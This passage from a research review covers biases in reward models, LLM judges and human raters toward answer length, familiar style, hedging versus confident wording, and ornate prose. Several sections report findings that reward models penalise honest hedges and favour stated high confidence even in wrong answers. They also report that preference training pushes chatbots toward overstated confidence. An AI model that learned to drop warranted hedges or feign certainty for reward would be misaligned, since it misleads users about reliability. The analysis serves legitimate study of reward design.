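Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for length. They didn't test how the curation caused it, but it may have taught reward models to penalize length itself. Suppose a developer adds many pairs in which the rejected answer is a padded copy of a good one. The reward model should learn that padding doesn't improve an answer. But it can reduce its training loss just as well by scoring longer answers lower, since the rejected answer is longer in every added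 pair. Unless the data also include pairs in which the longer answer is better, nothing in training corrects this.

The experiment may overstate the penalty. A fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, padded the solutions in a single rewrite, under instructions to make them at least two or three times longer. It could have muddled some steps as well as added words, and without a second rewrite, the comparison can't separate the two effects. A reader might also reasonably mark down a 480-word solution to a school maths problem, though giving a higher score to a wrong answer is much harder to defend.

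On ordinary answers, all four newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores (last column of the table). This doesn't contradict the maths results, because answers to different prompts vary in many ways, and the longer ones may contain more of what the user needed. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each of a set of everyday prompts, the correlation between length and score, ignoring its sign, averaged only 0.10 across the five models. Much of the apparent preference for length seems to disappear when the prompt stays the same, though this comparison also used different prompts and answers.

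The type of question matters too. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write answers to 24 questions about values, such as whether family is important, and to rewrite each answer in 16 styles that combined different levels of verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Five of the six graders, including two Skywork reward models, leaned towards the verbose versions, while the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, clearly preferred concise ones. One of the Skywork models appears to be the same Skywork-Qwen-8B that penalised padding in the maths test. If so, the same reward model can favour extra words in answers about values and penalise them in maths. People may well do the same, but the experiment didn't measure human preferences between the styles, so we can't tell from it whether the graders' preferences differ from people's.

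Machine graders did not consistently prefer longer answers in these experiments. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had a moderate preference for longer answers to casual questions, while newer models trained on more carefully selected data heavily penalised longer answers in mathematics. To find out whether a particular reward model favours length, a developer would have to test it on the kind of question it will grade.

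### Rewards for familiar writing

Graders may also respond to a whole manner of writing that no single feature captures. Fein and colleagues looked for this by measuring how closely an answer resembles the writing of a particular language model. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and text in its own manner tends to get high probabilities. But a simple, common sentence is predictable to every model, so the researchers subtracted the typical result from the other models on their panel:

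resemblance to model m = predictability of the answer to m − median predictability to the other models

If a Qwen model assigns the golden frost answer about honey a higher probability than Llama and Gemma models do, the answer counts as resembling Qwen's writing, even if all of the models assign it a fairly low probability.

The researchers computed this for ten language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, and correlated the results with scores from the same five reward models. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was about 0.1 for each reward model, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in one direction or the other for particular language models. By the researchers' rough calculation, resemblance to a model's style is associated, on average, with about 1% of the variation in how answers rank, and with 4% to 16% in the stronger cases.

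The correlations persisted when the researchers changed the panel of models and the details of the calculation. But they did not test the effect of rewriting an answer in Qwen's style while keeping its content the same, so a positive correlation could arise because a reward model scores a familiar style higher, or because answers that resemble a good model's writing are often good.

If familiarity does raise scores, reward models could score ornate prose higher without favouring imagery in general. A reward model trained to favour one family's writing would reward that family's habits, whether flowery or plain. The effect of ornate prose on scores would also vary between reward models, which fits the mixture of positive and negative correlations. Fein and colleagues didn't examine which stylistic habits were involved, so their data don't show whether ornament was among them.

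### How close these tests come to ornate prose

None of the experiments so far adds or removes figurative language. Jargon and length are partial substitutes, because ornate prose, like technical prose, uses uncommon words where plain ones would do, and imagery takes up space. But the golden frost answer contains no technical terms apart from glucose, and someone who dislikes "hemodynamic homeostasis" might enjoy "liquid amber". An ornate sentence can also be short.

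Reading difficulty is a somewhat closer measure of ornateness. Most of the graders in *EVALUESTEER* favoured the harder-to-read versions of an answer, which suggests that elevated vocabulary may make AI graders more likely to favour an answer. But long sentences and abstract terms also make a text harder to read, and neither requires imagery.

The closest evidence is a test of whether one reward model gives higher scores to refined wording. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model had scored one answer above another. To check a reason, they added the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the reason was right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

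Researchers identified six features that might raise scores without improving an answer, based on 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. One, which they call "polished prestige style", is formal or refined language that makes similar content seem more expert. In their example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%."

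He and colleagues also report, in a broader summary of the same reward model's preferences, that it favors answers that address the request plainly, with little embellishment or digression. The two findings are compatible, because a grader can prefer "anticipate" to "expect" and still mark down an answer that digresses to describe bees. But ornate prose often combines grand vocabulary with decoration, so one finding predicts that this model would score the golden frost answer higher and the other predicts that it would score it lower.

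The evidence for either preference is also weak. The paper doesn't estimate how much refined wording raises a score. In its main tests on this reward model, only about 45% of the reasons proposed by the best version of the method passed both checks. The six features should be more reliable than that because the researchers had filtered the proposals they came from, but each check used a single rewrite. An editing model that made a sentence more refined could also have improved its grammar, a problem that rewriting twice is meant to solve.

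Searches of preprints found no controlled experiment that varies the imagery or descriptiveness of a text and asks graders which version is better. Such an experiment is feasible and may exist elsewhere. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) already uses much of the method needed. It has language models write several abstracts for the same research content, each in a different persona, such as a cautious or a visionary writer. An LLM judge then compares the strength of the abstracts' rhetoric, but not their quality.

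## How graders treat hedged and cautious answers

A cautious answer can take at least four forms. If someone asks whether grainy honey is safe, a chatbot might hedge ("I think it's fine"), add a caveat ("It's fine, but never give honey to a baby under one"), refuse ("I can't advise on food safety") or be vague ("Honey changes with age, and a lot depends on storage"). Only the hedge and the caveat answer the question.

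Many studies combine some of these kinds of response. In the vote records, refusals lost far more often than admissions of uncertainty, so a measure that mixes the two will make hedging look less popular than it is. Clear grading instructions can separate them. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gave an LLM judge separate labels for refusals, correct answers and incorrect ones, and told it to count "maybe X or Y" as incorrect unless every candidate was right. On a sample of single-answer questions, the judge's labels matched a human annotator's 98% of the time.

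### Hedged answers and reward models

In an early test of expressed uncertainty, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant scored hedged answers far below plain ones. The answers were to questions about capital cities and used 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these gaps predict that raters would choose a plain statement over an emphatic one 96% of the time and over a hedged one more than 99% of the time.

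The choices in the reward model's training data were much more even. Zhou and colleagues searched four of its datasets for hedges and emphatic phrases. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so texts with hedges were chosen about 47% of the time. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, or about 48%, which shows no preference for emphatic wording. In direct comparisons, plain text was chosen 9% more often than emphatic text, while hedged text was chosen 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text.

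Zhou and colleagues conclude that human raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. Even that may be too strong a conclusion for such small differences. The comparison did not hold the texts' content fixed, and hedges often accompany unreliable answers, which raters would have good reason to reject. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so humans may not have made its choices.

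More recently, Fein and colleagues ran tests using complete answers known to be right or wrong. They began each answer with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and used the same five reward models that they had tested for length. The questions came from four test sets covering school maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Because a specific answer always followed the opening, the tests measured the effect of stated uncertainty separately from that of refusal or vagueness.

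Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model capable of judging the question should rank the four possible answers in this order, from best to worst:

1. correct and direct
2. correct but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and direct

A hedge may make a correct answer slightly less useful and should make a wrong one less harmful, but a correct answer should always score higher than a wrong one, whether or not either is hedged. None of the five reward models reliably scored answers this way. The table gives simple averages over the four test sets. A perfect reward model would score 100% in the first two columns of results.

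| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong one | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong one | Accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

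All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one on average. The only exception among the twenty combinations of model and test set was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which chose the hedged version 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

DeBERTa, the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, lost the least accuracy, at 9.4 points. But it picked the correct answer only about half the time even without a hedge, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The four newer models penalise hedges more consistently.

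The penalty for hedging also had little to do with whether the reward model could answer the question. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged version 100% of the time, both on the maths questions it ranked correctly and on those it got wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B did better on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the direct version in 85% of the cases it ranked correctly but only 24% of those it didn't.

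The size of these effects may depend on the wording. The opening contains two hedges, "I'm not entirely sure" and "I think", and makes up much of a very short response. A single "probably" in a long answer might lower the score far less. The test is therefore better evidence that reward models penalise hedging than of how much they would penalise it in ordinary conversation.

### Stated levels of confidence

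An answer can also express uncertainty with a confidence rating. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to answers from RewardBench, an earlier version of the standard test set for reward models. They chose the number at random, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and 7 to 10 for high, and compared copies of the same answer with high and low ratings.

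Both a reward model and a model trained with DPO, which contains an implicit reward, consistently favoured the copy with the high confidence rating, whether the original answer was the better or the worse one in its pair. Preferring high confidence in a good answer is reasonable, but preferring it in a bad answer rewards a misleading claim. When the researchers gave the worse answer a high rating and the better answer a low one, the models picked the worse answer much more often.

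Leng and colleagues suggest that this preference helps explain why chatbots overstate their confidence. They compared two pairs of models before and after preference training, using multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The models' ratings of their own confidence varied widely before the training but were mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers, because some reward models favoured particular numbers. For each question, they recorded which label gave the correct answer its highest score, and whether the reward model could pick out the correct answer. If the preference for confidence were well founded, "high" would score best mainly on questions where the reward model could pick out the correct answer.

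The correlation between the two was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and zero for DeBERTa. So some models' responses to stated confidence partly reflected what they could judge. But a good result with labels did not carry over to ordinary wording. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest correlation, yet lost 27 points of accuracy when the correct answer began with a hedge.

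### Hedged answers and LLM judges

LLM judges can penalise hedges even when they only have to check an answer against a key. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers used GPT-4o to add emphatic phrases or hedges to 2,000 answers to factual questions. Human annotators checked that the results sounded natural. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be marked, and decided whether the marked answer was correct. The table covers correct answers originally written by GPT-4 and gives the share that each judge accepted.

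| LLM judge | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Emphatic wording did not help any of the judges. Hedging hurt four of the five, though Llama-3-70B lost only 3 points while GPT-4o lost 19. The researchers conclude that more capable judges are less affected, but GPT-4o's result is an exception. Some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", sound like the start of a refusal, and a judge may have treated them as one.

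In a second task, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. When both responses were plain, GPT-4o picked the correct one 93.3% of the time. When the correct response was hedged and the incorrect one was plain, its accuracy fell to 88.3%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%. GPT-4o's drop of 5 points is much smaller than the average drop among the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, but this comparison is rough because the questions and hedges were different.

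A small penalty on each answer can overturn a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses only, its share fell to 22.8%, so a developer who used this result to choose a model would pick the weaker one. Part of that fall may be defensible, because in many of these pairs both responses were correct, and a judge could reasonably prefer the one that sounded sure.

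None of those judges is a current model. In a newer study, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven other language models score hedged and confident versions of answers to 100 job interview questions on a five-point scale. The confident answers averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower. The paper's abstract gives the difference as 25.6%, which is close to the gap as a percentage of the hedged average.

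This study didn't isolate the effect of expressing uncertainty, because its hedges included "sort of" and "kind of", which can make an answer vague. The researchers read the reasons for the final hiring decisions and found complaints about missing detail in 60 of 66 interviews with hedged answers and 53 of 66 with confident ones. The judges may have mistaken a difference in style for one in content, or the hedges may have made some details less clear. Interviewers also judge the person as well as the answer, which gives them a reason to care about confidence that someone asking a chatbot about honey doesn't have.

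### Do people prefer confident errors?

Many writers on AI believe that human raters reward confidence at the expense of truth. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) claims that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over a hedged but accurate one. The essay has no rating data of its own, so the claim needs to be tested against data from other sources.

The best evidence that graders miss more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The authors instructed five language models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, paid crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and carefully checked a sample themselves. In the assertive answers, the crowdworkers marked errors in 2.2% of cases and the authors in 24.6%. In the cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%.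 The crowdworkers thus reported about a tenth as many errors as the authors in assertive answers, and more than half as many in cautious ones.

The sample covered only 300 answers across five versions of the instructions, and the researchers knew what they were testing, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap is large, and it appeared even though the crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. An assertive tone seems to make people less likely to notice false claims.

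Answers rated as more assertive also tended to receive higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence that raters dislike hedging, because they had to judge how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one. The cautious instruction also changed what the models said, so a low rating for a cautious answer may have little to do with its tone. The instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out when they compared error rates, but other answers had changed in substance too. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin.

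In an earlier part of the same study, which used no special instructions, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other fault. Factual errors lowered it much less, which may be because crowdworkers cared less about them or because errors are harder to spot than refusals.

Hedging hardly affects people's verdicts when they can see the correct answer. The researchers who tested LLM judges against an answer key gave the same task to nine people, three for each style of wording. They were 87.3% accurate on both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones, although they agreed with one another somewhat less about the hedged answers. The researchers concluded that people show no bias against hedges. But these people were marking answers as right or wrong, and someone who accepts a hedged answer as correct might still prefer a direct one.

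None of these studies had people choose between a hedged correct answer and a confident wrong answer to the same question, so DeVilling's version of the claim remains untested in people. The human data show only that people often miss errors in assertive answers and, in some preference data, lean slightly against hedged text. A rater who picks a confident wrong answer may believe it is correct, and might choose differently after checking. The claim fits reward models better, since three of the five that Fein and colleagues tested scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time.

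### What a hedge is worth to the person asking

A defender of these graders could argue that hedging makes a correct answer less useful, because it sends people to check something that was already right. In an experiment that helps measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities with the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later. People relied on 89% of the emphatic openings, 86% of the plain ones and only 10% of the hedged ones. They therefore treated a plain statement as almost as certain as an emphatic one, rather than as neutral.

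In later versions of the game, people saw the full answer. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up instead. If people relied on answers at the rates from the first experiment, a plain correct answer would be worth 0.86 points on average, a hedged correct answer 0.10, a hedged wrong answer −0.10 and a plain wrong answer −0.86. Fein and colleagues consider this same order ideal.

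The defence therefore holds when both answers are correct. Adding a hedge to one of them lowers its value to the user by about 0.77 points, so a grader should prefer the direct version. But the same hedge raises the value of a wrong answer by the same amount. A hedged correct answer is also worth almost a full point more than a plain wrong one, so the defence doesn't justify a reward model that ranks the plain wrong answer higher.

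How sure a model should be before it drops the hedge depends on the stakes. Suppose that relying on a wrong answer costs L points instead of one. Relying on an answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if

p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 1, as in the game, an answer is worth relying on if it is more likely right than wrong. If acting on a wrong dose of medicine is nine times as bad as acting on the right dose is good, the answer must be more than 90% likely to be right. A hedge could be valuable in that answer even if it would be irritating in one about capital cities.

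People also seem to recover more easily from needless hedges than from confident errors. When Marvin's wording matched its accuracy, people made the right decision in 97% of rounds. A second group saw Marvin give five confident wrong answers early in the game. They were right in 76% of the miscalibrated rounds and 86% of the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again. A third group saw five correct answers with needless hedges. They were right in only 66% of rounds at first, but later in 98%. Each group had about 25 people, so these percentages are rough.

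Hedges help only if they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged an AI's messages about where it had placed pieces in a puzzle. They thought hedged messages were less likely to be correct, but the hedges helped them tell right placements from wrong ones. The researchers had used the true placements to decide where to hedge. When they instead placed about as many hedges according to the model's own measured uncertainty, people did not benefit in the same way.

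Other experiments also found that hedges can help people while making the advice less appealing. In a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), first-person hedges made people's own answers more accurate, but reduced their confidence in the model's answer and their willingness to act on it. If those people had been rating answers for a training dataset, they might well have given the hedged answers lower scores, even though those answers were more helpful.

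An AI can express uncertainty without losing people's confidence. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty led to more trust, greater satisfaction and better performance than poorly judged ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gave people information about a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Their confidence in the AI's answers was lowest in the baseline condition, at 3.24 on a five-point scale. This result was exploratory, and the study did not test phrases such as "I think", but it suggests that people do not always mark an AI down for being open about uncertainty.

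### Why a fixed penalty discourages honest hedging

The reward models' penalty matters because of what it teaches a policy. Suppose a reward model gives R points to a correct answer and W points to a wrong one, and deducts c points for a hedge in either case. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average scores are:

direct answer = pR + (1 − p)W

hedged answer = pR + (1 − p)W − c

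The direct answer scores c higher than the hedged one for every value of p. A policy gets a higher reward by leaving out the hedge whether it is 95% or 10% confident, so training gives it no incentive to indicate its confidence.

A hedge can pay only if it gains something when the answer is wrong. If it costs c points on a correct answer and gains g points on a wrong one, hedging earns more on average when

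p < g / (c + g)

If c and g are equal, as in Zhou and colleagues' game, the policy should hedge whenever it is less than 50% sure. But the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested usually scored a hedged wrong answer lower than a direct one, which makes g negative. Hedging would then never be worthwhile, however unsure the policy was. Fein and colleagues reduced this penalty by altering the reward models' internal activations.

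A different scoring rule can make honesty the best policy at every level of certainty. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Turned round so that higher is better, it is

score = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows the scores for a model that has a 60% chance of being right.

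| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating certainty earns 0.60 on average, and stating 60% earns 0.76. Too much caution also lowers the score, and stating 20% earns the same 0.60 as stating certainty. If the true chance is p and the stated chance is q, the average score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only the last term depends on the stated chance, and it is zero when q equals p, so stating the true chance earns the highest average score.

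Such a rule is hard to apply to ordinary prose because most hedges have no agreed probability. Zhou and colleagues found that people varied widely in whether they relied on phrases between certainty and doubt. A developer could ask for numerical probabilities instead, but few people want a percentage after every sentence.

The rule also requires someone to know whether the answer is right, and many requests have no answer key. If crowdworkers judged correctness, they would probably miss many of the errors in assertive answers, as they did in Hosking and colleagues' study, and the score would again reward models for sounding sure.

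## How lay readers and professional writers judge ornate prose

Vote records and rewritten chatbot answers contain too little figurative language to show whether people like ornate writing. Studies of essays, poems and fiction come closer, but most of the readers in them were judging an author or a piece of literature, not the usefulness of an answer.

### Needlessly long words

Most undergraduates admit to making their vocabulary more complex on purpose to seem intelligent, according to *Consequences of erudite vernacular utilized irrespective of necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006). Oppenheimer, a psychologist, tested whether this works. In an experiment that the website Neatorama described in 2009, he used a thesaurus to replace simple words in several writing samples with showier ones, and 71 students read the original and altered versions. The more complex the language, the less intelligent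 they thought the author. This was one of three experiments on complexity, and Quillette's *Stupid Is as Stupid Writes* (2018) reports that all three found a negative effect.

A word from a thesaurus often doesn't quite fit the sentence, so the students may have been penalising misuse as well as showiness. They also judged the author's intelligence rather than how much they enjoyed the writing. Still, people also disliked jargon in the controlled rewrites of chatbot answers. Both findings concern hard words, so they may not apply to ornate phrases that any reader can understand, such as "golden frost".

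### Poems that are easy to follow

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that readers tended to prefer ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets. They took five fairly short and not very well-known poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, whatever their quality. In one experiment, which had 1,634 participants according to Smithsonian Magazine, each person read five real poems and five imitations of the same poet and guessed which were which. Their guesses were slightly less accurate than chance. In the other experiment, people rated five human and five AI poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, imagery, originality and rhythm, and tended to rate the AI poems higher.

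Porter and Machery think the AI poems did well partly because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they said "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than the AI ones. About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year at most. Such readers may lack the time or interest to work out a difficult poem, and they get more from a first reading of an AI poem that plainly states one mood or theme.

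In *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the paper's claim that AI poetry is "indistinguishable" from human poetry. He proposes attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a lone couplet or a set of four-line stanzas with one of two basic rhyme schemes. This simple rule is right for about 88% of both the AI poems and the human ones. Davis therefore thinks participants would have scored very well if they had first seen a few examples of each kind. He also points out that some of the imitations were partly copied. One "Chaucer" poem was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and one "Dickinson" poem began with a whole stanza by Emily Dickinson.

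Davis finds almost no original thought, metaphor or phrase in the fifty AI poems, but he accepts Porter and Machery's explanation of why people liked them. He considers it perfectly reasonable to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem to a difficult one. He also suspects that the choice of poets mattered, since most of them did not write for a mass audience. Rudyard Kipling or Robert Frost might have done better against the AI poems.

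The poetry result is better evidence that readers like accessible writing than that they like ornament. Davis describes the AI poems as having easier vocabulary than the human ones, no literary or historical allusions, and hardly any alliteration. Readers who valued dense or elaborate language for its own sake should have preferred the human poems. But a text can be both decorative and easy to read. One of the ChatGPT poems calls art "a beacon of hope", a figure of speech that is easy to understand. People may like imagery as long as it is familiar, in which case the golden frost answer could still appeal to them.

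There is also older evidence that some readers like grand writing. For *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards asked students to comment on thirteen poems without telling them who wrote them. George Orwell later wrote, in a passage that Davis quotes, that the students highly praised a piece of "completely spurious bombast" by Alfred Noyes and responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell didn't say how many students liked or disliked each poem, and his view of which poem was bombast is a matter of taste.

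### What ordinary readers choose in fiction

Fiction provides more direct evidence about imagery. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 people to each read 100 pairs of literary passages and pick the one they preferred from each pair. The passages were mostly about 150 words long and came from old and recent novels, poetry, workshop stories and an amateur fiction forum. In 600 of the 2,000 pairs, one passage was written by a human and the other by Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1.

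Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed little. Their average agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. To find the preferences they shared, the researchers used a language model to identify 13 concepts in the passages, such as suspense, metaphor and sensory imagery, and to rate how strongly each passage showed them. They then estimated how each concept affected the majority's choice. Readers as a group favoured suspense, themes of personal identity and vivid sensory imagery. They leaned slightly towards metaphor and personification, and disliked repetition and sentence fragments.

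So ordinary readers do seem to like descriptive writing in fiction, though the estimated preferences were small. Only six of the 60 readers chose human passages more often than AI ones. If the AI passages also contained more imagery, some of the apparent preference for imagery could be a preference for another quality of those passages. For example, they may have been easier to follow, because the models wrote them to order, while the human passages were random extracts from longer works and could begin in the middle of a scene.

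Before seeing any passages, the readers answered a survey about their habits and tastes, including how much they cared about "skillful and rich language". Their answers only weakly predicted their choices. Given a person's survey answers and demographic details, OpenAI's o4-mini predicted 61.4% of that person's choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may reflect o4-mini's ability to predict what readers like in general, because without any information about the readers, it predicted the majority's choices about as well as the best trained model did.

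A reader's past choices seem to be a better guide than a survey to whether that reader likes rich language, but it is unclear whether a developer would learn much more from them. A model trained on 90 of a person's choices predicted up to ten others with 75.8% accuracy. But Chung and colleagues tested this model after each of ten rounds of training and reported the best result, which inflates the figure. Someone who guessed ten pairs by tossing a coin, repeated this ten times and kept only the best score would average about 74%. The inflation here should be smaller, because successive rounds of training give similar predictions. A simpler model trained on the same choices, without picking the best round, was only about 62% accurate.

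### What professional writers change

Professional writers have a more specific complaint about ornate AI prose. For Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, eight writers edited 200 AI paragraphs and described each fault in their own words. The researchers merged these descriptions into seven categories:

- awkward wording
- poor sentence structure
- unnecessary exposition
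- cliché
- purple prose
- lack of specific detail
- inconsistent tense

Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Most of the paragraphs were literary fiction, and the rest included travel writing, food writing and advice. The writers made 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and cliché for 17%. Purple prose was one of three other categories that together made up roughly 17%, so it was a fairly small part of what the writers fixed.

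This probably understates how ornate the models' writing usually is, because the prompts told them to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The categories also overlap. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, they often marked the same text but gave it different labels. One writer marked a passage about a sense of mystery "that gnawed at me" as purple prose, another called it a cliché, and the third left it alone.

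One passage edited for purple prose describes a mother who has just lost twenty thousand dollars. The model wrote, "The sobs emerged from this deep well of unspoken expectations", and the editor began instead with "She cried." The editor deleted the model's abstractions about "weary resilience" and "hopeful echoes" but kept its concrete details, the scraped knees the mother had bandaged alone and the birthdays she had missed. The new version repeats "She cried" four times. The *LiteraryTaste* readers tended to dislike repetition, so they might not have liked every part of this edit.

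These writers objected to figurative language that conveyed little, but they didn't want less description overall. They also treated a lack of specific detail as a fault, and fixing it usually made a paragraph longer. An LLM judge instructed to reward concise writing could therefore penalize the figurative language they disliked but fail to reward the detail they wanted to add.

Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs they hadn't edited, without knowing which was which: the original, one edited by a colleague and one edited by a language model. The colleague's version came first 65% of the time, and the original came last 60% of the time. The language model's version fell in between. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought the model's edits worked best on purple prose, where it mostly had to say the same thing more simply. The rankings show that these writers share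 standards, but they had similar training and had all used the same list of faults. Readers without that background might rank the versions differently.

### Turning edits into a reward model

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) expanded the collection to 1,282 paragraphs and paired each original with its edited version, treating the edited one as better. This gave them preference data without anyone having to vote. Because the two versions share most of their content, a reward model is less likely to learn irrelevant differences in subject or plot. The editors had also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing, and the researchers trained the model to predict these scores too.

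The best reward model picked the better text 74.3% of the time, averaged over five sets of comparisons. The results varied widely between them.

| Texts compared | Basis for calling one better | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs by well-known authors and AI imitations | Assumption that the author's is better | 99.8% |
| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | Expert rankings | 80.6% |
| AI paragraphs before and after editing | Professional writers' rankings | 72.6% |
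| Paragraphs by award-winning authors and students' imitations | Assumption that the author's is better | 67.3% |
| Creative writing by chatbots on Chatbot Arena | Users' votes | 51.0% |

The average overstates how well the model judges writing. In the first set, the model only had to tell human writing from AI writing, and a commercial AI detector scored 100% on the same pairs. The third row is the best measure of whether the model learned the editors' preferences, because the texts came from paragraphs held back from training and professionals had ranked them.

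The last row suggests that professional and popular taste differ. A model that predicted professionals' rankings fairly well did no better than chance at predicting Arena users' votes. If the public liked what professionals cut, the model would have picked the losing answer well over half the time, and it didn't. Arena users may have voted mostly on other grounds, such as the plot or whether the answer followed their instructions. Their votes were also hard to predict in general, and no system in the comparison got more than about 60% right.

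The researchers then tested the reward model on new writing with nine professional writers. They collected 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For each draft, a model trained on the editors' changes produced 20 revisions, and the reward model scored them all. The researchers discarded any revision that scored below the draft, then showed the writers the draft, a random remaining revision and the highest-scoring one. Three writers ranked each set without knowing how the versions differed.

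The top-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Revising a draft therefore helped only slightly, while choosing the top-scoring of 20 revisions helped much more. Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model about which of two versions was better 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed with it about 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point and about 80% when they were more than three points apart. A larger gap in scores therefore suggests a clearer difference in quality.

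### Unusual phrases that don't fit

One defence of ornate writing is that it is more original than plain writing. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined whether unusual wording is enough to make a phrase creative. They had 26 professional writers closely read passages of about 400 words, half from fiction in the *New Yorker* and half by language models with public training data. The writers noted whether selected phrases made sense on their own, made sense in the passage and were original. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

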